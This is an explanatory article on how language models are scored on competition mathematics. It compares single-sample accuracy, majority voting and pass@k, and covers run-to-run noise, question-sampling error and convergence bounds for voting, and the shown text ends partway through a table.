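# Majority Voting and Single-Sample Chain-of-Thought as Measures of What a Language Model Can Do on Hard Mathematics

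## Sampling answers, prompts and the scores built from them

Single-sample accuracy and majority voting are two ways of scoring a large language model on mathematics problems that have one correct final answer. In single-sample scoring, the model gets one attempt at each problem. In majority voting, it gets many attempts at each problem, and the evaluator scores the most common final answer. Both methods normally rely on a chain of thought (CoT), meaning reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. Majority voting usually gives the higher score, and people disagree about whether the difference shows an ability that single-sample scoring misses.

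### From probabilities over text to probabilities over answers

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates a probability distribution over text. The model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long solution to a contest problem can take many thousands of tokens.

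Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The limit is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one near-fixed answer per problem. Evaluators who want varied samples use a moderate temperature and often exclude the least likely tokens. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used greedy decoding when they wanted one solution from Google's Minerva model. When they wanted many, they sampled at a temperature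 of 0.6 from the smallest set of tokens that held 95% of the probability.

A small contest problem shows how this carries over to answers. Tom owns six marbles: one red, one green, one blue and three yellow ones that nobody can tell apart. How many different pairs can Tom pick? The answer is 7, since there is one all-yellow pair and there are six pairs of mixed colours. A model can arrive at 7 by many routes, and its probability of answering 7 is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end there:

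P(a | x) = Σ P(r, a | x), summed over every chain of reasoning r

Here x is the prompt, including the problem, and a is a final answer. The probabilities of all possible final answers make up the model's answer distribution for that prompt. The modal answer is the one with the highest probability.

Greedy decoding does not always return the modal answer. For example, the model might have three possible opening steps for the marble problem. One has a probability of 40% and always leads to 15, and the other two have probabilities of 30% each and always lead to 7. Greedy decoding follows the 40% opening and answers 15, although 7 has a total probability of 60%.

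### Putting the problem to the model

The prompt is part of x, so changing it changes the answer distribution. Three kinds of prompt matter most here, and the marble problem can illustrate each.

In direct answering, the evaluator gives the problem followed by a phrase such as "The answer is", and the model has to continue with a number without writing down intermediate steps.

Zero-shot CoT prompts instruct the model to reason but include no solved examples. Kojima and colleagues introduced the best-known version, which puts "Let's think step by step" after the problem. Their procedure prompts the model twice. The model first writes out its reasoning. The evaluator then feeds back the problem and that reasoning, adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and takes the number the model writes next as its answer.

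A few-shot CoT prompt puts several solved problems, with their reasoning written out, before the new one. Lewkowycz and colleagues used four. One asks how many times Terrell must lift two 15-pound weights to match the total from lifting two 20-pound weights 12 times. The solution calculates the total, 480 pounds, and divides it by 30 to get 16. The marble problem would come after the fourth solution, and the model would tend to continue in the same style. Few-shot prompts can also show only problems and answers, which makes them a form of direct answering.

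Many recent models write long chains of thought whatever the prompt, because their developers trained them to. For these models, "single-sample CoT" describes their ordinary behaviour, and telling them to reason may be redundant.

Majority voting takes more samples from the same answer distribution, whereas changing the prompt can change the distribution itself. With enough samples, the vote selects the model's most probable answer.

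### The tests

The standard older test is MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, at difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The marble problem comes from this collection. For a rough human comparison, the team gave 20 problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The language models the team tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

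MATH-500 is a subset of the same test. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, wanted more training data, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set and evaluated on the remaining 500. Other researchers then adopted those 500 as a substitute for the full test that takes less compute to run.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder. It is a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, with two papers a year of 15 questions each. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Evaluators usually pool the two papers into a set of 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

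Old contests are flawed tests because their problems and solutions are on the web and may be in a model's training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs of such contamination for AIME 2024. MathArena, their project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs models on new contests soon after they take place. Its more recent sets include the 33 problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) that do not call for a proof or a construction. They also include Apex, 12 especially hard problems from 2025 competitions, and the Apex Shortlist, 48 somewhat easier ones.

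The best models now score near the maximum on the standard contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (MathArena team, May 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT, and that the best scores are 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. These are averages over single attempts. Voting can add at most three points to a score of 97%, so large gaps between voted and single-sample scores can now appear only with weaker models or harder problems.

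### Finding and matching the final answer

All these scores depend on a program that finds the final answer in pages of reasoning and compares it with the official one. Evaluators fix a format to make the answer easier to find. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced voting over chains of thought, took the first number after the words "The answer is". MATH and MathArena use the LaTeX command that draws a box around an expression, and the program reads what is inside the box. Simple rules can make mistakes. For example, the rule that Kojima and colleagues used counts a reply of "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

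Matching is trivial for AIME, where both answers are integers. Elsewhere the same value can be written in many ways. Lewkowycz and colleagues stripped out units, currency signs and the comma in numbers like 1,000, then passed both answers to SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. They counted the two answers as equal if SymPy could simplify their difference to zero within five seconds, so 1/√3 matches √3/3. The algebra step raised the score of their mid-sized model on MATH from 26.5% to 27.6%. Matching also affects voting, because a program that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers splits the vote between them.

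When a model doesn't follow the required format, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to do almost every time, MathArena's program prompts it to restate its answer. A second language model also judges each answer, and people review the cases where its verdict differs from the parser's, which according to *Beyond Benchmarks* are fewer than 1%. Some solutions reach the length limit before giving an answer. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents the language model A.X K2, counts every response that reaches the limit as wrong.

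These scores don't check the reasoning, so a model that makes two errors that cancel out, or guesses well, gets full credit. Lewkowycz and colleagues read one greedy solution to each of 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of the correct final answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level the figure was 30%, though that estimate is rough because they had only 20 problems per level.

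### Three scores from ten samples

Suppose that a model attempts the marble problem ten times, at a temperature above zero, with these invented results:

| Sample | Reasoning in brief | Final answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One yellow pair plus six mixed pairs | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | Chooses 2 of 6, treating every marble as distinct | 15 | No |
| 3 | Counts the six mixed pairs, forgets the yellow pair | 6 | No |
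| 4 | Lists every pair by colour | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | Chooses 2 of 6, treating every marble as distinct | 15 | No |
| 6 | Six mixed pairs plus a same-colour pair for all four colours | 10 | No |
| 7 | Starts from 15 and removes 8 repeats | 7 | Yes |
| 8 | Chooses 2 of 6, treating every marble as distinct | 15 | No |
| 9 | Adds the four colours to the three yellow marbles | 7 | Yes |
| 10 | Counts the six mixed pairs, forgets the yellow pair | 6 | No |

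Sample 9 is nonsense that happens to land on 7, and the grading program marks it correct.

Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the expected share of problems that the model answers correctly with one attempt each. Four of the ten samples are right, so the estimate for this problem is 40%. Reports often average several attempts per problem in this way. MathArena averages four, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* averages eight. Older papers more often used one greedy answer per problem, which also gives a single-sample score but can differ from the average over several samples.

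Maj@k is accuracy when the evaluator samples k answers and submits the most common one. With all ten samples, 7 has four votes, 15 has three, 6 has two and 10 has one. The correct answer, 7, wins, so maj@10 is 100% on this problem. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. The same score is also called cons@k, self-consistency (Wang and colleagues' term) and maj1@k, which Lewkowycz and colleagues used to distinguish it from scores that accept any of the n most common answers.

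Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is correct. Here pass@10 is 100% as well. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this score for programming tasks and worked out how to estimate it without bias from a larger batch. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate for a problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

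where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

With k = 3 the scores differ. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten samples, and 20 of them contain no 7, so pass@3 is 100/120, or 83%. In a majority vote, 7 wins outright in the 40 choices that contain at least two 7s. In another 44, the three samples give three different answers, one of them 7, and a random tie-break picks 7 a third of the time. Maj@3 is therefore (40 + 44/3)/120, or 46%, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

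Changing one sample's answer can move the scores far apart. If sample 4 had ended in 15, pass@1 would fall only to 30% and pass@10 would stay at 100%, but maj@10 would drop to zero because 15 would lead by four votes to three.

A score for a whole test is the average over its problems. The voting gain, which can be negative, is maj@k minus single-sample accuracy for the same model, prompt and problems. Coverage is never lower than maj@k for the same samples, because a correct answer can win the vote only if at least one sample gives it.

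### Elicitation, and the question

To elicit an ability is to get a model to show something it can already do, whether by prompting, sampling, giving it tools or training it further. Kojima and colleagues took the effect of their one-sentence prompt as a sign of capabilities "hidden inside" the models. Underelicitation occurs when the test set-up holds the score down. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the open model DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 25% to 50% on a set of programming-style mathematics problems when the team raised the limit on code runs from 20 to 200. In another case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did significantly better without the phrase "think step by step".

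These scores measure what a model can do under different conditions. Pass@1 measures how often a user who asks once gets the right answer. Maj@k requires k samples instead of one, but the user can find the majority answer without knowing the right one. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the k samples, and Chen and colleagues describe that person as an oracle. Lewkowycz and colleagues preferred pass@1 and majority voting partly because pass@k gives more credit to right answers reached through wrong reasoning.

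The choice of measure affects conclusions about real models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 on four AIME problems near the top of the contest's difficulty range. GPT-5 scored 69%, which fits 11 correct attempts out of 16, and it solved each problem at least once in four tries. Epoch AI concluded that the model lacked reliability rather than capability, which treats pass@4, 100% here, as the measure of capability. Maj@4 could be anywhere from well below 69% to 100%, depending on how the correct attempts were spread over the four problems and whether the wrong answers matched.

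## What a single-sample score measures and how much of it is chance

Pass@1 is an expected value, so evaluators estimate it from runs, where a run is one attempt at every question on the test. Papers report three things as a single-sample score: the result of one greedy run, the result of one random run (at a temperature above zero), and the average of many random runs. Only the average is a good estimate of pass@1. A single random run is right on average but can miss by a lot on a short test. A greedy run measures accuracy under a different decoding method, and that accuracy can be higher or lower than pass@1.

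### Why a greedy run is a poor substitute

Greedy decoding would remove chance from the score if computers did exact arithmetic. But they round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the graphics processors (GPUs) add the numbers. That order can change with the type and number of GPUs and with how many prompts the software processes at once. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word, and the two solutions diverged from there.

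Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on AIME 2024 under 12 hardware set-ups. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a small model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1. Its accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware changed the greedy output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test. Averages of random runs vary much less. For the same 7B model in BF16, Yuan and colleagues measured a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.4 points for averages of 64.

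FP32 makes a greedy score repeatable, but the score still rests on one solution per question. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation into fixed differences between questions. In Miller's example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets the questions above 50% right and the rest wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

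Greedy scores also rank models differently from scores based on many random runs. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ran 20 models on four contests of 30 questions each, with 80 random runs and one greedy run per model. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The greedy rankings agreed with the 80-run rankings at a τ of 0.64 to 0.77, so roughly 12% to 18% of pairs of models were in the opposite order. Rankings from one random run per model agreed more closely with the 80-run rankings on all four contests, with an average τ of 0.76 to 0.81.

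### Random answers and the choice of questions

Chance enters a score in two ways. The model's answers are random, so its score on the same questions changes from run to run. The questions are partly chance too, because the contest's organisers could have set 30 others of the same kind. Miller treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a very large pool, which leads to a simple formula. With N questions and K runs,

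variance of the score = (V_q + V_a / K) / N

Here V_q is the variance of the model's solve rate across questions, and V_a is the variance of a single answer to a given question, averaged over questions, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

Suppose a test has 30 questions, and a model always solves 15 of them and solves each of the other 15 half the time. Its expected score is 75%. Only the second 15 questions cause variation between runs, and they behave like 15 coin tosses, so the number of correct answers has a variance of 15 × 1/4 = 3.75 and a standard deviation of 1.94 questions, or 6.5 percentage points. About two thirds of runs would score between 68% and 82%. Averaging 16 runs divides the standard deviation by √16 = 4, reducing it to 1.6 points.

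A new test from the same pool would probably not have exactly 15 questions of each type. The two solve rates, 100% and 50%, are both 25 points from the mean, so the standard deviation between questions is 25 points. Dividing by √30 gives an error of 4.6 points from the choice of questions, however many runs the evaluator makes. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

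| Runs averaged | Error from random answers | Error from choice of questions | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 4.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 4 | 3.2 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 16 | 1.6 points | 4.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 64 | 0.8 points | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |

Which column to use depends on the claim. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Wang notes that the error from random answers is enough for someone who cares only about a particular set of questions, such as the published questions of a driving test. A claim about competition mathematics in general needs the combined error. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise treats the problem as the unit in its error bars for AIME and HMMT, because repeated runs do not add new problems.

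Each AIME exam is designed to run from easier to harder questions, so real exams may differ from one another less than sets of questions drawn at random from a pool would. The calculation of the question error assumes such random draws.

### Measured variation on AIME-sized tests

The run-to-run error in the worked example is realistic. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran small open models on AIME 2024 ten times each, changing only the random seed. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the 7B version averaged 52.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3. For most models that scored above 10%, the standard deviation was between 3 and 7 points. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, it was 0.3 points for both distilled models, though that figure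 comes from three runs.

The paper also mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points. That is too high for independent answers to 30 questions. The standard deviation would be at most 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The 15 points may be the difference between the best and worst runs.

Noise this large can produce apparent progress. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests after adding reinforcement learning to the 1.5B distilled model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the AIME 2024 evaluation, the first Open-RS model averaged 28.9%, against 28.7% for the distilled model. DeepScaleR, another descendant of the distilled model, did improve, averaging 37.0%. Its gain of 8.3 points is well above the run-to-run error on the difference, which is about 2.6 points with ten runs per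 model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, but the developers of the models they surveyed had based their published AIME 2024 scores on anywhere from 1 to 64 runs.

Papers from 2026 report similar variation. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) gives standard deviations over eight runs of below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA (a larger set of graduate-level science questions), and below 0.5 on its other tests. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of one family of training methods, warns that a 3-point gain from a single run on AIME, which is less than one question, is usually noise.

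Scores averaged over eight runs still vary noticeably between evaluations. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) evaluated the small model Qwen3-1.7B three times, averaging eight runs each time. The averages were 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024, and 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on the February 2025 HMMT. Pass@8 varied even more, with the same HMMT runs giving 46.7%, 33.3% and 50.0%. Some evaluators now use more runs. For example, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) used 32 for its AIME scores.

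The number of runs needed to rank models depends on how close their scores are. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the 20-model ranking study, tested how many runs it took for the ranking of 11 models by average accuracy to settle into the order given by 80 runs. It took an average of about 27 runs on the Brown University Math Olympiad and 44 on HMMT. The paper proposes that evaluators declare no winner while the models' uncertainty intervals overlap. Those intervals account only for randomness in the models' answers to the given questions, so a model that wins by this rule could still lose on next year's contest.

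Most of these measurements come from small models with middling scores, which can vary the most between runs. The best models reach an expected score of 97% on recent AIME exams, where the standard deviation of one run on 30 questions is at most 3.1 points.

### Comparing two scores on the same questions

The difference between two models' scores can be more precise than either score. If both models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when the evaluator compares them question by question. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them. If the evaluator runs each model once and doesn't compare question by question, the difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With question-by-question comparison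 and averaging over many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough.

Pairing the comparison usually makes randomness in the models' answers a larger source of error than the choice of questions. On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of questions typically caused less than half as much error as this randomness. Extra runs therefore help more when comparing two models than when measuring one.

The voting gain is also a paired difference, since both scores come from the same questions. The best baseline is the average accuracy of the k samples that voted, which requires no extra samples. If a paper subtracts the score of one greedy run instead, all the error in that run carries over into the gain. On a 30-question test, an apparent gain of 3 or even 6 points could then be due to chance. Pairing reduces the error from the choice of questions but doesn't eliminate it, since voting helps on some questions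 and hurts on others.

### What repeated samples are worth

Survey statisticians know this problem from households. People who live together tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them is less informative than interviewing five strangers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the statisticians' correction to language models, with questions as the households and attempts as their members. If a model makes n attempts at each question, the effective number of samples per question is

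n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same question, with the question drawn at random from the pool. It equals V_q / (s(1 − s)), where s is the model's mean accuracy. If every question is equally hard for the model, ρ is 0 and each attempt counts as a full independent sample. If the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, ρ is 1 and repeated attempts add no information. For values in between, n_eff rises towards a ceiling of 1/ρ as attempts are added.

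In the worked example V_q is 0.0625 and s(1 − s) is 0.1875, so ρ is 1/3. Sixteen runs count as 16/(1 + 15/3), or about 2.7, and adding more runs can never raise this above 3. The 480 answers from 16 runs estimate the model's general accuracy about as precisely as single answers to 80 different questions. Treating all 480 as independent would give an error of 2.0 points instead of 4.8.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from public logs in which two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem. For the two models, ρ was 0.48 and 0.61 on MATH, and 0.47 and 0.41 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The ceilings are therefore between 1.6 and 2.5, so Bay and Yearick conclude that 10,000 samples per problem carry about as much information about the benchmark mean as two independent samples.

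This conclusion is about generalising to new questions. On a fixed set, repeated attempts are almost independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem by a smaller Llama model, and found a correlation of only 0.0007 after allowing for each problem's difficulty. Averaging 10,000 runs on a fixed set therefore reduces the error to a hundredth of its single-run size. Every extra run helps to show which of two models is better on AIME 2026 itself, but runs after the first few add little information about contest problems in general. The formula also does not apply to the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on the model's most probable answer.

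Their advice for estimating a benchmark mean is to stop at about 1/ρ samples per problem, roughly two here, and use the rest of the budget on more problems. That makes sense when more problems are available. In the worked example, one run on 120 questions has a combined error of 4.0 points, which is lower than any number of runs on 30 questions could achieve. But AIME supplies only 30 new questions a year. On those alone, stopping at three runs would leave a combined error of 5.9 points, while 16 runs would reduce it to 4.8. Pooling contests is one way to get more questions. When Hariri and colleagues pooled their four contests into a set of 120 questions, the average τ between one-run and 80-run rankings rose to 0.87.

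### Stability, and G-Pass@k

An average does not show how a model's successes are spread over the questions. The model in the worked example scores 75% because it has mastered half the test and tosses a coin on the rest. Another model could score 75% by having a three in four chance on every question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced G-Pass@k to tell such cases apart. It is the probability that at least a required share τ of k attempts is correct, averaged over the questions. (This τ is unrelated to Kendall's.) If c of n samples are correct, the estimate for one question is

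G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from τk, rounded up, to k

Each term is the probability that exactly j of k samples drawn from the n are correct. Four of the ten marble-problem samples were correct, so with k = 3 the probability of at least one correct answer is 83%, which is pass@3. The probability of at least two is 33%, and the probability of three is 3%.

For the two models that average 75%, the scores with k = 16 would be:

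| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | At least 8 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the questions, solves the rest half the time | 75% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Solves every question 75% of the time | 75% | 100% | 99% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues sampled 48 answers per question from models of late 2024 and early 2025. On LiveMathBench, their own collection of competition and exam problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.1% with greedy decoding and 69.5% when 16 answers all had to be correct. On their AIME 2024 set, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 60.3% but scored 15.6% when 16 answers all had to be correct.

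These large drops, which the team presents as evidence of unstable reasoning, are to be expected from any model that is less than almost perfect. A model that solves a question 95% of the time gets it right 16 times out of 16 only 44% of the time. Comparisons between models with similar ordinary scores are more informative. Mistral-Large and NuminaMath-72B-CoT scored 41.6% and 40.8% on LiveMathBench with greedy decoding. When all 16 answers had to be correct, Mistral-Large still scored 32.9%, while NuminaMath fell to 14.2%. Someone who asks once and cannot check the answer would have good reason to prefer Mistral-Large, because it is almost always right on more questions.

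An evaluator who has already made many runs to estimate pass@1 can compute G-Pass@k without extra sampling. However, *Don't Pass@k* found in simulations that rankings by G-Pass@k took more runs to settle than rankings by average accuracy.

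## What a majority vote computes

Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting over chains of thought as a replacement for greedy decoding. The method needs no extra training and no second model to judge the solutions, because the vote depends only on the final answers.

The best-known result in "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" comes from testing PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The prompt contained eight solved problems. The team sampled 40 solutions to each test problem at temperature 0.7, took a majority vote, and repeated the procedure ten times. Greedy decoding scored 56.5%, and the vote averaged 74.4%. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 went from 60.1% to 78.0%. Both gains were 17.9 points over a single greedy run, so they combine the effect of voting with the effect of switching from greedy decoding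 to sampling.

Counting answers works because each chain of reasoning appears in the samples in proportion to its probability. In the marble problem, there are too many chains leading to 7 to add up their probabilities directly, but the share of samples that end at 7 estimates the total. The vote picks the answer with the highest estimate.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, which reduced PaLM's score to 59.9%. A probable solution already appears more often among the samples, so this weighting counts its probability twice, and a few solutions can outweigh all the others. Adjusting the weights for solution length made them nearly equal and gave a score of 74.1%, almost the same as a plain count.

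### Convergence to the modal answer

If a model is strictly more likely to give one answer to a problem than any other, the probability that the majority vote returns that answer approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

The modal answer has probability p*, and any rival has a lower probability p. Each sample adds one to the modal answer's lead over the rival if it ends at the modal answer, subtracts one if it ends at the rival, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. On average, the lead grows by p* − p per sample. The samples are independent because the software makes fresh random choices for each one. By the law of large numbers, the lead divided by the number of samples, k, therefore approaches p* − p as k grows, and the probability that the rival has caught up falls to zero.

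That argument covers only one rival answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) points out that a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can give only finitely many answers. The probability that at least one rival catches up is at most the sum of the probabilities that each does. Each of those probabilities goes to zero, so their finite sum does too.

This argument holds whether or not the modal answer is correct. On a single problem, maj@k therefore tends to 100% if the modal answer is correct and to zero if it is wrong, even if the model often gives the right answer. On a whole test, maj@k tends to the share of problems whose modal answer is correct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Inference Scaling Laws* and showed that the expected score approaches its limit exponentially fast. The exception is a problem where two answers are exactly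 tied for first place, because the winner of the vote then remains random.

### A plurality is enough

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about juries choosing between two possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its two premises, that jurors are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance of being right, above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the jury (counting only odd sizes) and tends to 1. If each juror's chance is below one half, the majority's chance falls towards zero.

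Real jurors are rarely independent. They hear the same witnesses, so one convincing liar can mislead most of them. According to the encyclopedia, the votes may be independent once the evidence is fixed, but then the second premise can fail, because on some bodies of evidence each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The same is true of repeated samples from a language model. They are independent given the problem, but the model may be more likely to be wrong than right on that problem, in which case more votes make a correct majority less likely.

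With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if each voter is less than 50% likely to choose it. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting among any number of options. They proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a probability above 10% of choosing the right one is enough.

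In the small Llama model's MATH-500 attempts that Bay and Yearick examined, the right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it made up more than half of the attempts on only 20%. The model usually got the answer wrong on more than half of the problems that the vote got right. The vote succeeded on those problems because the model's errors were scattered over many different answers.

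### The same accuracy with opposite limits

Consider two problems on which a model has a single-sample accuracy of 40%. On one, its errors are split between two wrong answers with a probability of 30% each. On the other, they all go to a single wrong answer with a probability of 60%. With random tie-breaks, the vote does as follows:

| Votes | Errors split 30/30 | Errors all on one answer |
|---|---|---|
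| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 44.7% | 31.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

With three votes, the right answer wins on either problem if at least two samples give it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. When all the errors agree, this is the only way it can win. When the errors are split, the three samples can also give three different answers, with a probability of 6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.216. The tie-break picks the right answer in a third of these cases, which adds 0.072 to its probability of winning.

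Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proved in general that single-sample accuracy doesn't determine the size of the voting gain, or even whether it is positive. If the right answer has probability q, splitting the errors evenly between two answers instead of putting them all on one raises three-vote accuracy by q(1 − q)²/2. For any q between 1/3 and 1/2, as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the errors are split this way and zero if they all fall on one answer.

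Maj@2 always equals single-sample accuracy. If the two samples agree, the second doesn't change the answer, and if they disagree, the evaluator has to choose between them at random. When there are only two possible answers, any even number of votes gives exactly the same accuracy as one fewer vote, so four votes are as accurate as three, and six are as accurate as five.

Wang and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that correct solutions agree with each other more than incorrect ones do. That hypothesis may be less reliable for models that reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared otherwise identical models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

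### How many samples the vote needs

The limit is useful only if a realistic number of samples gets close to it. Suppose that the right answer has probability p₁ and is the modal answer, and that the wrong answers have probabilities p₂, p₃ and so on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give this bound:

P(the vote is wrong) ≤ Σ exp(−k(√p₁ − √pⱼ)²), summed over every wrong answer j

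The square roots come from a standard argument called a Chernoff bound. We pick a wrong answer j and a number s greater than 1. Starting from 1, we multiply by s for every sample that ends at j and divide by s for every sample that ends at the right answer. After k samples, the product is at least 1 exactly when j has at least as many votes as the right answer. The probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least 1 is no greater than its average, so the average of the product is an upper limit on the probability that j ties or beats the right answer.

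Each new sample multiplies that average by

1 − p₁ − pⱼ + p₁/s + s·pⱼ

This factor is smallest when s = √(p₁/pⱼ), where it equals 1 − (√p₁ − √pⱼ)². After k samples, the average is this factor to the power k. Since 1 − z ≤ e^(−z), the average is at most the term for j in the bound. Adding up the terms for all the wrong answers completes the proof. By the same argument, if some wrong answer j is more probable than the right one, the probability that the vote is correct is at most exp(−k(√pⱼ − √p₁)²).

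At the same single-sample accuracy, a majority vote needs more samples when the most common wrong answer is nearly as frequent as the correct one. Take an accuracy of 40%. If there are two wrong answers at 30% each, (√0.4 − √0.3)² is about 0.0072, and the bound reaches 5% at 514 samples. If there are six wrong answers at 10% each, (√0.4 − √0.1)² is exactly 0.1, and the bound reaches 5% at 48 samples, about a tenth as many.

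The bound overestimates how many samples are needed. For the two rivals at 30%, it requires 514 samples for a 5% error, while a normal approximation gives about 250. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a slightly sharper version, which skips the step from 1 − z to e^(−z), but here that lowers the requirement only to 512. *Rethinking Neural Thickets* has a simpler bound, (number of answers − 1) × exp(−kγ²/2), which uses only the modal answer's margin γ over its closest rival instead of the full vote shares. It requires 738 samples for the rivals at 30% and 107 for the rivals at 10%.

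The margin alone is a poor guide to how many samples a vote needs, because the same lead is easier to detect between two rare answers than between two common ones. Detecting a lead of 15% over 5% takes about a quarter as many samples as detecting a lead of 40% over 30%, though both are ten-point leads. When both answers are common, their vote counts vary more by chance, and this variation can hide the difference between them.

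List and Goodin calculated how often the right option wins outright, counting ties as failures. The sets of probabilities in this table all start with the right option, at 40% or 51%:

| Probabilities of the options | 11 votes | 51 votes | 301 votes | 1,001 votes |
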